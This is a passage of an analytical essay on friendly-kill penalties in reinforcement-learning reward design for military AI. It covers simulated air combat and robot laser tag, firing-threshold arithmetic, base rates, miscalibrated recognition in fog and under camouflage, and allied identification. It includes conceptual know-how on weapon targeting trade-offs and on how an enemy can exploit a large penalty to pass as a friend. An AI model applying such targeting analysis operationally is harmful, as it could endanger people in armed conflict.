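How well a friendly-kill penalty protects teammates also depends on the rest of the scoring. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, deducted 2 points for a friendly kill and 5 for leaving the map, but the fighting software lost nothing when an enemy shot it down. Suppose an enemy and a teammate are both in an aircraft's line of fire, and the aircraft will die if it doesn't shoot. Under the 2023 scoring, the aircraft loses nothing by holding fire and half a point by destroying both, so holding fire is better unless it could expect to gain more than half a point by staying alive. Under the 2025 scoring, the friendly-kill penalty is the same, but the aircraft loses 2 points by holding fire and still only half a point by shooting, so shooting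 is better.

### The commander has no such penalty

Besides the fighting policy, the system has a policy for escapes and a third, called the commander, which decides whether each aircraft should flee, attack the nearest enemy or attack the second nearest. The escape policy loses the same 2 points for killing a teammate. It can still fire, but it earns nothing for destroying an enemy, so its training gives it little incentive to take risky shots.

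The commander gets 1 point when one of its aircraft destroys an enemy. It loses 1 point when one of its aircraft goes down and 2 when one leaves the map. It can also gain a tenth of a point for a sensible order or lose a tenth for a senseless one. Selmonaj and colleagues left the friendly-kill penalty out of the commander's scoring and did not explain why.

Leaving the penalty out of the commander's reward may do little harm, because the commander is trained only after the other two policies are frozen, so each aircraft keeps whatever caution it has already learned. The commander might also lose 1 point for a friendly kill, if the simulator counts it as an ordinary loss. But the commander decides who attacks whom, and it could send two aircraft at the same enemy from opposite sides without being penalized for the danger this creates. Coordination problems were the largest cause in the US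 Army's direct-fire cases. If the same is true of software teams, the penalty may be most useful in the commander's reward.

### Punishing the victim as well

Selmonaj and colleagues also compared three ways of distributing the points. In the first, described above, only the shooter loses points for a friendly kill. The second also takes 2 points from the victim. The third gives each aircraft its own points plus half of its teammates' points, including their penalties. For a team of two aircraft, A and B, the three designs assign points as follows.

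| Event | Only the shooter pays | The victim pays too | Half of rewards shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A destroys an enemy (1.5 points) | A +1.5, B 0 | A +1.5, B 0 | A +1.5, B +0.75 |
| A destroys B | A −2, B 0 | A −2, B −2 | A −2, B −1 |
| An enemy destroys A | A −2, B 0 | A −2, B 0 | A −2, B −1 |

The victim of a line-of-fire accident is penalized along with the shooter because it could have avoided the accident by flying somewhere else. If only the shooter were penalized, the victim's policy would learn about the danger only from the points it could no longer earn after being shot down. The extra penalty was intended to make both aircraft more careful.

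They trained and tested the designs in two-against-two fights, with one aircraft of each type on each side. The scripted opponents steered toward the nearest aircraft, fired more readily the better they were lined up, and occasionally fled at random. They had 400 cannon shots to the learning side's 200. The researchers chose these opponents, the most predictable of the serious ones, to make the comparison more consistent. Each test ran for 1,000 episodes. A win meant both opponents had gone down, and a draw meant each side still had at least one aircraft when time ran out.

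No design was clearly best in the training curves, but in tests the aircraft performed best when only the shooter was penalized and worst when they shared rewards. Penalizing the victim too reduced friendly kills, but the authors described a slight reduction in every kind of event they counted, along with a notable increase in draws. They interpreted this as more cautious behavior. They concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and they kept the weaker penalty.

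I would be careful with that conclusion, someone from an air force might reply, because it depends heavily on what counts as performance.

A team wins these tests when both opponents go down, even if one of its aircraft has shot down its partner. A measure that ignores friendly deaths is likely to favor a design that does less to prevent them.

If every kind of event became rarer, the learning side also lost fewer aircraft to the enemy, so the stricter design lost fewer aircraft overall. But on the Office of Technology Assessment's U-shaped curve, losses rise once the rules are strict enough. The likely explanation is that aircraft that avoid fighting also get shot at less. Caution looks less harmful in the simulator than it would be in a war, because an enemy that survives an episode does no further harm.

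It is also unclear whether the aircraft became more careful or just less active. If enemy kills and friendly kills both fall by a tenth, the aircraft still kill as many teammates for each enemy they destroy. Friendly kills per enemy kill, or per shot, would measure care better than the raw count, but the authors don't discuss either ratio. They also don't mention repeating the training from different random starting points, so a slight difference between two designs could be partly chance.

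A bigger gap is that all three designs include the 2-point penalty for the shooter, so the experiment can't show how many friendly kills that penalty prevents. It shows only that extending the penalty to the victim seems to have had a small effect, with somewhat fewer wins.

### When penalties make software passive

The extra draws may be a mild form of a common problem in reinforcement learning. If an action is risky and doing nothing carries no penalty, the software may learn to do nothing.

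This can happen early in training, before the software has learned to aim. Suppose an untrained aircraft fires at random, and each burst has a 2 percent chance of destroying an enemy and a 2 percent chance of destroying a teammate. With the scoring above, a burst earns 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 2 = −0.01 points on average, while holding fire earns 0. Training will therefore make the aircraft fire less often. It will then have fewer chances to learn that a well-aimed shot earns points, and it may never learn this.

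One remedy is to make early success easier. Selmonaj and colleagues trained the fighting software in five stages. The first opponents hovered in place, the next moved at random, and the scripted opponents came after those. If a stationary target raises the chance of an enemy kill to 6 percent, the average burst in the example earns +0.05 points, so training favors firing. The researchers introduced the stages to simplify early learning in general and found that software trained without them performed worse, but they did not test whether passivity was the reason.

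*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023), a study based on a master's thesis at Sapienza University of Rome, describes a clearer case of passive software in a survival game. Two software players in a walled room could hit each other with a short-range weapon and pick up items that restored their health. A safe zone shrank over time and eventually vanished, and players outside it slowly lost health. Each player earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive.

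In the simplest version, the game continued until both players were dead, and the players almost always attacked when a rival came within reach. In two other versions, the game ended when only one player was left, and the dead player lost a point. The players learned to leave each other alone, and kills almost disappeared. In one of these versions, they swung their weapons constantly when nobody was near and almost stopped when a rival came into range. Fanti called them "pacifist" agents.

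The players probably became peaceful because killing a rival ended the game, and with it the killer's chance to earn points by surviving, rather than because of the 1-point penalty. A player that killed with 200 steps left to live would give up 200 points. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of losing points for killing in general, rather than the effect of a friendly-kill penalty. It is still relevant because the players learned the selective restraint that such a penalty is supposed to produce, though they applied it to an opponent.

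Larger rewards for kills did not easily reverse this. In a fourth version, Fanti gave 100 points for a kill and took away 100 for a death. Kills rose slowly during training but stayed close to zero, and the players' behavior became erratic. Fanti reasoned that surviving a long game could still be worth more than winning an early fight. Setting a friendly-kill penalty poses a similar problem, because its effect depends on all the other rewards and penalties the software can receive.

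### Sharing rewards and the credit-assignment problem

Sharing rewards among teammates did worst in the tests by Selmonaj and colleagues, although it gives each teammate a direct interest in the others' survival and so might be expected to prevent friendly fire. The likely reason is the credit-assignment problem. When several players receive points for a joint result, the training algorithm can't easily determine whose actions earned them.

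When each aircraft kept its own points, both types averaged about 1 point in training. When they shared points, the agile aircraft with rockets scored higher than before and the other type scored lower. The authors suspected that the weaker type had become what researchers call a lazy agent, one that contributes little because it also earns points from its partner's successes. If an aircraft gets 0.75 points whenever its partner destroys an enemy, training reinforces its recent actions, even if it was flying in circles.

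Reward sharing misdirects penalties in the same way. An aircraft loses a point whenever one teammate shoots down another, even if it was nowhere near them. The problem grows with the size of the team. In a team of five, each aircraft receives half of the points of four others, so if all of them score alike, its teammates' results count twice as much as its own. This could easily obscure a penalty for its own bad shot. Reward sharing is off by default in *hhmarl 2D*, the code that Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues released in 2023.

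Fanti found something similar in two-against-two games where teammates shared all their rewards. Late in training, one player on each team often died early by standing outside the safe zone, while its partner survived much longer. The early death did not directly reduce the team's points, so training did little to correct it. These games provide no evidence on friendly fire, because the rules did not let players attack their teammates.

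These results favor penalizing only the aircraft that fired. They don't rule out all forms of sharing, since Selmonaj and colleagues tested only a one-half share and applied it to rewards for kills as well as penalties. A design that shared only the friendly-kill penalty would be closer to their second version, in which the victim is also penalized.

### Laser tag with real robots

*Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (Li and Zhao, 2026) moved from simulation to physical robots. It trained small wheeled robots to chase an enemy robot around an arena 4 meters square and hit it with a weak laser. One to three robots attacked a single enemy, which tried to get away.

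An attacker loses 10 points if a teammate enters its shooting zone, the same penalty as for hitting an obstacle or the edge of the arena. Unlike the penalty in the dogfight simulator, this one applies as soon as a teammate is in danger, whether or not a shot hits it. That seems a better design for training. In the dogfight simulator, a cannon with a 70 percent chance of destroying its target will fail to destroy a teammate 3 times in 10, and the shooter then gets no penalty for an equally reckless shot. Penalizing the danger also gives the software many more examples to learn from, since near misses are more common than hits.

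The penalty affects the physical robots only indirectly. Li and Zhao first trained a "teacher" policy in simulation, giving it the exact relative positions of robots and obstacles and deducting points for its mistakes. They then trained a "student" policy, without penalties, to copy the teacher's movements using only camera images. An object detector marks enemies and teammates in the images, and the researchers made this easier by coloring the enemy robots red and the attackers white.

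The policy controls only how the robot moves and turns. A fixed rule fires the laser when the enemy is close to the center of the camera's view and appears large enough to be within about 3 meters. As described, the rule does not check for teammates. So the penalty can teach a robot to position itself where teammates are out of the way, but not to hold fire.

The results don't show whether the penalty worked. Li and Zhao counted hits on the enemy and collisions with obstacles, but they didn't report how often a robot hit a teammate or compare the results with training without the penalty. The collisions are the nearest substitute, since they carried the same 10-point penalty. The teacher hit an obstacle in 10 percent of its trials, which lasted about 70 seconds each, even though it had exact positions. The student did so in 36 percent, both in unfamiliar simulated scenes and on the real robots.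 Avoiding obstacles may be harder or easier than keeping teammates out of the line of fire, so these figures can't be used as a friendly-fire rate. They do show that a behavior can remain common even when training deducts many points for it.

### Simulators where the question doesn't arise

Much of the recent work on air combat has no penalty for killing teammates. The group behind the dogfight simulator left it out of a later, three-dimensional version. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) rewards kills and subtracts 5 points for crashing or getting shot down and a tenth of a point for every shot. The deduction for shots might reduce stray fire as a side effect, but nothing in the scoring refers to teammates.

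They trained the policies that steer and shoot in one-against-one fights, because they thought that information about more aircraft might make precise maneuvers harder to learn. Those policies receive data only about their own aircraft and the nearest enemy, so they could not learn to hold fire for a teammate. The commander does receive the position of the nearest teammate, but it doesn't control the cannon. The researchers reported that their software won 83 percent of fights between teams of ten. They did not specify whether cannon fire in this simulator can hit a teammate. If it can, the software's own aircraft would be at risk of hitting each other in such a crowded fight.

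Two studies from 2026 involve long-range missiles instead of cannon. In Li, Liu and Gao (2026), *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, an aircraft goes down only if an enemy missile hits it or it runs into the edge of the battlefield. Teammates can't shoot each other down, so a friendly-kill penalty would never apply. The software also doesn't receive the position of the aircraft's teammate.

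*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does provide information about teammates. It gives the whole team points for each kill and takes points away for each loss, but it has no separate term for a friendly kill and doesn't specify whether a missile can hit its own side. It probably can't, since the two studies may well share a simulator. They have three authors in common, and both use two-against-two fights on a battlefield of 200 by 100 kilometers, with four missiles per aircraft and the same starting altitude and speed. If teammates could hit each other, the deduction for a loss would also penalize friendly kills, though the penalty would fall on the whole team.

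Researchers who want to compare training methods can reasonably leave friendly fire out of their simulators. But a high win rate in such a simulator, such as the 87 percent Liu and colleagues reported, is no evidence that the software is safe to fly beside. If shots pass harmlessly through teammates during training, the software doesn't learn to avoid hitting them. Anyone who moved it to a more realistic simulator would have to train that behavior from scratch, or add a rule that blocks shots when a teammate is in the way.

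## What can a penalty achieve when the sensors may be wrong?

A weapon in the field has only an estimate of which side a contact is on, unlike the software in Selmonaj and colleagues' dogfight simulator. A friendly-kill penalty can protect a friend only if that estimate gives some indication that the contact may be friendly. Simple algebra shows how the penalty and the estimate combine.

### When firing pays

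Suppose a weapon has detected a single contact and can either fire or hold. Let *q* be the probability that the contact is friendly. Destroying an enemy earns *g* points, letting an enemy go costs *m* points, and killing a friend costs *L* points. Holding fire against a friend costs nothing. The expected scores are:

fire: (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*

hold: −(1 − *q*)*m*

Firing pays when the first number is larger than the second, which works out to:

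*q* < (*g* + *m*) / (*g* + *m* + *L*)

With *g* = 1, *m* = 0 and *L* = 2, roughly the proportions in the dogfight simulator, the system gains by firing whenever the chance of killing a friend is below one third. Lowering that limit to 1 percent requires raising the penalty *L* from 2 to 99.

| Penalty *L* | Highest acceptable chance of killing a friend, if a missed enemy costs 0 | The same, if a missed enemy costs 10 |
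|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 85% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The last column is closer to the situation of a ship defending an aircraft carrier. A penalty that looks strict can permit a lot of friendly fire once the designer also penalizes missed enemies.

The rule is a version of a standard result about mistakes that differ in severity. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form and pointed out that it can be right to act as if the less probable answer were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a weapon with a penalty of 99 should hold fire against a contact that is 98 percent likely to be hostile.

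Only the ratio of *L* to *g* + *m* matters. Elkan also warned against measuring gains and losses from different baselines, an easy mistake here. A developer might award 1 point for destroying a missile because that saves a ship, and deduct 1 point for missing it because that loses the ship. This counts the ship twice, and with *L* = 2 it raises the limit from a third to a half. The harm from a miss also varies from contact to contact, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles this by giving each case its own cutoff.

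The rule covers only one contact and one shot, and it leaves out later consequences, such as an ally withdrawing its aircraft after an accident. It also assumes that the shot always kills. Dropping that assumption does not change the limit if the weapon hits friends and enemies equally often and ammunition is free, because the hit rate cancels out.

The largest omission is the choice to wait and look again. *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models this choice at a checkpoint, where software must determine whether an approaching stranger is neutral or hostile. It can give a hand signal, use a loudspeaker or set off a flare bang, then observe whether the stranger stops or keeps coming, but each step the stranger takes leaves less distance in which to find out.

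A second look can improve the average score more than any change to the penalty. Suppose a contact has a 20 percent chance of being friendly and the penalty is *L* = 2. Firing at once scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points on average. If a closer look would settle the question but takes 0.1 points off the score, looking first and firing only if the contact is hostile averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points, and no friend dies. With a penalty of 99 and no second look, the weapon does best by holding fire, which scores nothing. But a tank crew or a ship under missile attack may not have time for a second look.

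### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

The probability *q* depends on the base rate as well as the sensor. Suppose a sensor flags 99 percent of enemies as hostile and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of friends. Its *q* in a war with 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, the ratio the Defense Science Board gave for Iraq in 2003, would differ from its *q* in a small training game with one friend and two enemies.

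| | War | Training game |
|---|---|---|
| Friends wrongly flagged | 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 | 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 |
| Enemies flagged | 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 |
| Friends among all flagged contacts | about 80% | about 0.05% |

The same flag from the same sensor is nearly conclusive in the game and usually wrong in the war.

A policy trained in the game will learn to fire at flagged contacts under almost any penalty. With *g* = 1 and *m* = 0, firing at a flagged contact scores higher in the game than holding fire unless the penalty exceeds 1,980, so penalties of 99 and 1,000 produce the same behavior. If that policy were used in the war, it would fire at about four friends for every enemy.

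Training the policy in the war's conditions doesn't solve the problem either. In those conditions, firing at a flag raises the expected score only if the penalty is below about a quarter of a point. A penalty of 2 stops the weapon from firing at all, so raising it to 99 changes nothing. If the software receives only a yes-or-no flag, its only sensible policies are to fire at flags or never to fire. No penalty can make it hit the enemy and spare the four friends, because the flag doesn't distinguish between them.

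For only 1 percent of the contacts flagged in the war to be friendly, the sensor could wrongly flag no more than about 2.5 friends in a million, an error rate 400 times lower than 0.1 percent. The number of wrong flags also depends on whether that rate applies to each flight or to each observation. At 2.5 per million flights, the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 would have produced about 0.1 wrong flags. But Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and if a system judged each observation separately, two million observations at the same error rate would produce about five wrong flags.

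Mathematically, a change in the base rate is easy to correct. Elkan proved a theorem that converts a probability learned under one base rate into the probability under another. With odds, the conversion is a single multiplication. In the training game, a flag means odds of 1,980 to 1 that the contact is an enemy. The odds before any flag are 2 to 1 in the game and 1 to 4,000 in the war, which is lower by a factor of 8,000. Dividing 1,980 by 8,000 gives odds of about 1 to 4 that a flagged contact in the war is an enemy, so the chance that it isn't is about 80 percent, as in the table.

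Applying the correction to a weapon is harder. Somebody has to know the new base rate, which can change within an hour when a strike force returns. The software also needs a probability to correct. Elkan advised estimating probabilities first and then computing the decision from them explicitly. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually maps observations directly to actions, so the base rate of its training games is mixed in with everything else it learned. This seems a good reason to keep identification and the firing decision in separate programs.

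The way classifiers are usually tested doesn't help much. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argued that researchers should judge forecasts across a range of cutoffs and base rates. Its review of papers from major machine-learning conferences found that most relied on a single fixed cutoff or on the quality of the top-ranked results. A figure such as "99 percent accurate" can be nearly useless to an air-defense crew even if it is true in the laboratory.

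Military planners do use the base-rate argument in the other direction. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses why planners might accept more recognition errors in a war over the western Pacific than in a city. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's image-recognition program, said people had told her that once commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea, nearly everything in it is hostile. She added that the side using such weapons would have to be very careful about its own vessels. The argument is sound only while there are no friendly ships in the area. If one enters, it faces a weapon that was set up on the assumption that every ship there is hostile.

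### Moving along the trade-off, and moving the trade-off itself

Most recognition software produces a graded score rather than a yes-or-no flag, so a larger penalty raises the score needed to fire. But it can't change how well the scores separate friends from enemies.

The table shows the size of the effect in an example with 1,000 enemies among 4 million friends, where the weapon follows the firing rule with *g* = 1 and *m* = 0. The example assumes that the scores of friends and enemies follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one cutoff gives the error rates above (1 percent of enemies missed, 0.1 percent of friends flagged). It also assumes that a sharper sensor moves the curves about 18 percent further apart.

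| Penalty *L* | First sensor: friends shot | First sensor: enemies missed | Sharper sensor: friends shot | Sharper sensor: enemies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 147 | 8 | 35 |
| 99 | 0.7 | 371 | 0.4 | 115 |
| 999 | 0.07 | 539 | 0.05 | 201 |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 99 nearly eliminates friendly fire with the first sensor, but the weapon then misses 371 enemies instead of 147. Better sensing reduces both kinds of mistake. With a penalty of 99, the sharper sensor leads to less friendly fire and fewer missed enemies than the first sensor does with a penalty of 2.

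With a penalty of 2, the firing rule lets the weapon take a shot with up to a 33 percent chance of hitting a friend. Only about 3 percent of the shots taken with the first sensor hit friends, because most of them are much less doubtful than the rule allows.

These figures overstate what the penalty can achieve, because real errors rarely follow bell curves so far from the average. A friendly aircraft may look hostile if its transponder is dead or if another aircraft's track is attached to it. Suppose this happens to 1 friend in 10,000 and gives it a score indistinguishable from an enemy's. At 4,000 friends per enemy, 0.4 such friends will appear for each real enemy, so at least 29 percent of the contacts that look most hostile will be friends, whatever the cutoff. With a penalty of 2 the weapon will still fire at these contacts, and with a penalty of 3 it will never fire at all.

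Selmonaj and colleagues saw more draws when they also penalized the victim. The change looks like movement along a fixed trade-off of this kind, though theirs did not involve judging identities.

### Confidence that is too high

The firing rule also assumes that the software's probabilities are right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it reports 80 percent confidence, it is correct about 80 percent of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in changed conditions, explains that calibration often fails when the images differ from the training images. The software may become overconfident or underconfident, and the error may vary with the type and size of the object.

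A penalty of any size can fail if the system is overconfident. An experimental US Air Force program for recognizing targets did well in ideal conditions but failed badly when officers changed the angle of the sensor. According to the headline of the 2021 Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the true rate was more like 25 percent. The general who disclosed the case said the program was "confidently wrong," according to a 2026 account in Military Times.

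That program looked for missiles, but its numbers show what would happen in a weapon that sorts friends from enemies. If the software reports a 90 percent chance that a contact is hostile, the firing rule favors a shot under any penalty below 9. With a penalty of 8, the software would calculate an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points. If the true chance is 25 percent, each shot loses 5.75 points on average. A designer who foresaw the problem could set the penalty above 9. But software that reports 99.9 percent would need a penalty above 999, and the designer doesn't know in advance how overconfident the software will become.

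Researchers have found the same weakness in radar. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ways of correcting overconfidence on a standard set of 3,671 military radar images. It describes a mismatch between training and test images as a significant problem for calibration, especially when the training set is small. Military training sets are often small because there are few labeled images of a rival's newest vehicles.

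It would help if a weapon could detect that its accuracy had fallen, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains why this is difficult. When radar echoes in the field differ from those in training, detectors tend to assign high confidence to wrong answers. Their outputs and the new echoes are generally not enough to determine their accuracy without further assumptions about how conditions have changed. A weapon could therefore be wrong about most of its targets without any sign of this in its own data.

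Good calibration also has limits. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which researchers corrected a detector's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It adds that cutoffs tuned on familiar data do not guarantee any particular miss rate when conditions change. Corrected confidence scores would still be valuable in a weapon, because the penalty can prevent mistaken strikes when the software's uncertainty is measured accurately. The weapon would hold fire in fog and spare friendly forces, but it would also fail to stop most of the enemies it was there to stop.

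*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual cost-based cutoffs because they can't guarantee an error rate when the classifier is overconfident and they force an answer in every case. It instead studies letting software abstain when its uncertainty makes an automatic decision risky. Abstaining is useful only if a person or another system can review the case in time.

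### Fog, camouflage and unfamiliar ground

The best recent measurements suggest that recognition falls a long way in bad weather, and sooner than a simple comparison of good and bad weather would show. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of small drones filmed from the ground. It scored a detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. A detector trained only on clear images scored 56.7 in clear air and 2.2 in the thickest fog. The lightest fog alone caused about a third of that loss. By the third level, the share of drones that the detector found had fallen from 92 percent to 38 percent.

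Mixing foggy images into the training raised the score from 8.8 to 40.8 in moderate fog, but it helped little in the thickest fog, where the score reached only 9.3. In clear air, the overall score fell by 9.1 percent, and the share of false detections rose from about 3 percent to about 5 percent. That is a small loss for an airport that wants to know about drones, but for a weapon that fires at whatever it detects, the extra false detections in good weather might matter more than the gain in fog.

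The fog was artificial and thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. When the fog was spread evenly, the score fell less steeply, from 49.2 at the lightest level to 11.4 at the heaviest. More important here, the videos do not distinguish friends from enemies, so the experiment mostly measured missed targets, which endanger the people the weapon is meant to protect, rather than misidentified friends.

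Camouflage is a closer test of misidentification. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Dutch defense research institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On the seven types for which they could also find camouflaged examples, the detector scored 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, followed by netting. The photographs were mostly close-ups in which a person could clearly see a vehicle, so the main difficulty was telling which type it was.

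The researchers then used image-editing software to paint artificial camouflage onto the training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9 without hurting performance on uncovered vehicles, but about 17 points of the gap remained. Even drawing plain black bars across the photographs raised the score to 62.6, so much of the benefit came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. The score also doesn't show which mistakes are dangerous. The seven types included the Russian T-90 and the American M1A2, and confusing those two would usually be far worse than confusing two allied tanks. Friendly crews camouflage their vehicles too, which may make it harder for their own side's software to recognize them.

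Results from actual operations are less precise but show the same pattern. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to recognize objects in drone video, and much of its early training footage came from the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that when the military used the software in the Philippines, where the background was largely green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, the software couldn't recognize objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and its detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The scores recovered after the Americans gathered new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the software, but this took time. On drone boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking.

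Retraining is a remedy, then, though a slow one for the first days of a war. Cleaning up the image is less promising. *FogDrive* (2026), a study of simulated driving in fog, compared programs that remove haze from images before a detector examines them. The programs could restore details that the fog had obscured but could not recover those it had erased, and most of the loss in detection remained. Training the detector on foggy images worked better because the detector learned to use the faint evidence that was left.

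Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, explained what this means for an autonomous weapon whose recognition software nobody can fully inspect. Commanders could keep such a weapon away from conditions that confuse it only if they knew which conditions those were. Snow and sea spray are obvious once someone has reported them, but a change in camera angle is less obvious.

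### Training with errors in it

A simulator applies the penalty using each target's true identity, which a weapon in the field never receives. If the weapon destroys a friend it had classified as an enemy, its own records will not mark the shot as a mistake. A developer who later retrained the software on those records might reward it for the kill.

The difference matters most when the simulator also supplies the true identities as input. Training then never includes a friend that looks like an enemy, so the policy does not learn caution about doubtful contacts. A better design would corrupt the identities that the software receives while still basing the penalty on the true ones. If a contact marked hostile sometimes turned out to be a friend, training would push the policy toward something like the firing rule. Its degree of caution would be right for the error rates and base rates that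 the designer had chosen, which might differ from those in war.

Researchers have tested penalties with sensors that misreport a target's position, though not its identity. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023) added random errors to the enemy's reported position in simulated one-against-one dogfights. The software earned up to 1 point per step for staying behind its opponent and lost up to 1 for letting the opponent get behind it. As they raised the error setting from 1 to 40, the best score fell from 107 to 19.

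The researchers recovered part of the loss by giving the software its last eight observations instead of just the latest. This raised the best score from 19 to 45 at the highest error setting but made no real difference at the lowest. The method works because the simulated errors were random and independent from step to step, so they tended to cancel out. Many identification errors don't cancel out this way. If a friendly aircraft's transponder is dead, eight unanswered queries are hardly more informative than one. The simulation also had no friendly aircraft, so it can't show how noise affects friendly fire.

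In another experiment, described in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated aircraft had to reach a safe point without entering the range of enemy missiles. It started with an outdated map of the missile sites and a forward-looking sensor that could correct the map. Sometimes the sensor missed a site's new position, and the aircraft flew into range. A heavier penalty for entering missile range would not have revealed the site's position, but it might have taught the aircraft to search more carefully or stay further from uncertain areas.

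### When the enemy wants to be misidentified

Unlike fog, an enemy can deliberately exploit the software's errors. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognizes targets in radar images, lists electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations among the threats such software must withstand. An adversarial perturbation is a change, often small, designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Older forms of deception, such as decoys and camouflage, can also cause wrong answers.

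Deliberate deception undermines the arithmetic above. Elkan's correction for a new base rate assumes that enemies look as they did in the training data, but an enemy may try to change how it looks. An error rate measured in tests is an average over ordinary cases. If an opponent finds the one case in a thousand that the software gets wrong and can reproduce it, the software may fail far more often in combat than it did in tests.

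A large penalty makes it easier for an enemy to pass as a friend. With *L* = 2 and *m* = 0, the enemy has to push the software's estimate of *q* above one third to make the weapon hold fire, but with *L* = 99, an estimate above 1 percent is enough, so a much poorer disguise will work. A designer can offset this by increasing the penalty for missed enemies, but that also raises the risk to real friends. A better defense is to compare several independent kinds of evidence, such as a coded reply, a radar signature and the place where the aircraft took off, because the enemy then has to fake all of them consistently.

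## What changes when the friendly side is a mixed team?

A friendly-kill penalty protects only those the system counts as friends. In the dogfights of Selmonaj and colleagues, the simulator assigns every aircraft to a permanent side at the start. In a war, someone has to decide who belongs on the friendly side, give the weapon a way to recognize them, and keep the list current as allies arrive, codes expire and the enemy captures equipment.

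Leaving an ally off the list of friendly forces is worse than setting the penalty too low. If the dogfight simulator counted an allied aircraft as an enemy, destroying it would earn 1 to 2 points instead of losing 2, so training would teach the software to attack it. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would never apply to that aircraft.

An entry on the list that is too broad can protect an enemy. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reports an early theory that the drone that struck Tower 22 was mistaken for a friendly drone due back at about the same time. If that theory is right, the expected return worked like a temporary entry on the list that covered anything arriving around then.

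### Allies with different equipment

An air-defense weapon can detect an ally's aircraft as well as any other, but if the ally's transponder can't respond to the weapon's query, someone has to give the weapon data on where the ally is flying.

In the earlier example, with 100 friendly aircraft, 5 enemies and 1 in 20 friendly transponders faulty, a silent aircraft was friendly half the time. Now suppose that 20 of the friendly aircraft belong to an ally whose transponders cannot answer the battery's query. Four of the other 80 have faulty transponders, which makes 24 silent friends and 5 silent enemies. A silent aircraft is now friendly 83 percent of the time. Software trained with the first fleet would still treat a silent aircraft as equally likely to be friend or enemy, and it would have no way to sense that the fleet had changed.

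Militaries mostly handle mixed teams by buying compatible identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Ordinary transponders used to be too heavy for small drones. Shephard Media's *DoD approves miniature IFF transponder* describes a transponder that weighs 53 grams, draws 3.5 watts and works with Mode 5, NATO's newer encrypted mode. The Defense Post reports that Spain signed a contract in 2024 to equip its ground-based air defenses with Mode 5.

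Allies with compatible hardware still need to share keys, which is partly a political decision. The keys can be used to make a country's own weapons hold fire, so it has to trust its allies not to lose them. Allies also need matching procedures. Poor coordination between allies apparently contributed to the German frigate's near miss in the Red Sea, and may have contributed to the Kuwaiti shootdowns.

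*Instant friend or foe identification for stealth devices* considers how allies' devices that have never met can recognize each other, as when a mission has lost equipment and needs replacements. Each device carries settings loaded before deployment, so it can identify a friendly neighbor without contacting anyone else and before revealing its own presence. This would suit a drone that must stay hidden. But without outside contact, the drone presumably can't find out that the enemy has recently captured one of the devices it lists as friendly.

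### Soldiers and robots on the same side

Soldiers on foot are harder to identify than aircraft because they carry no transponder, and a drone's camera picks up little more than their shape, heat, clothing and movement. Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops* describes an effort to teach drones to recognize Russian soldiers by their uniforms and movement. This protects Ukrainians only to the extent that they look different from Russians, and mud, winter clothing or a captured coat can remove much of the difference.

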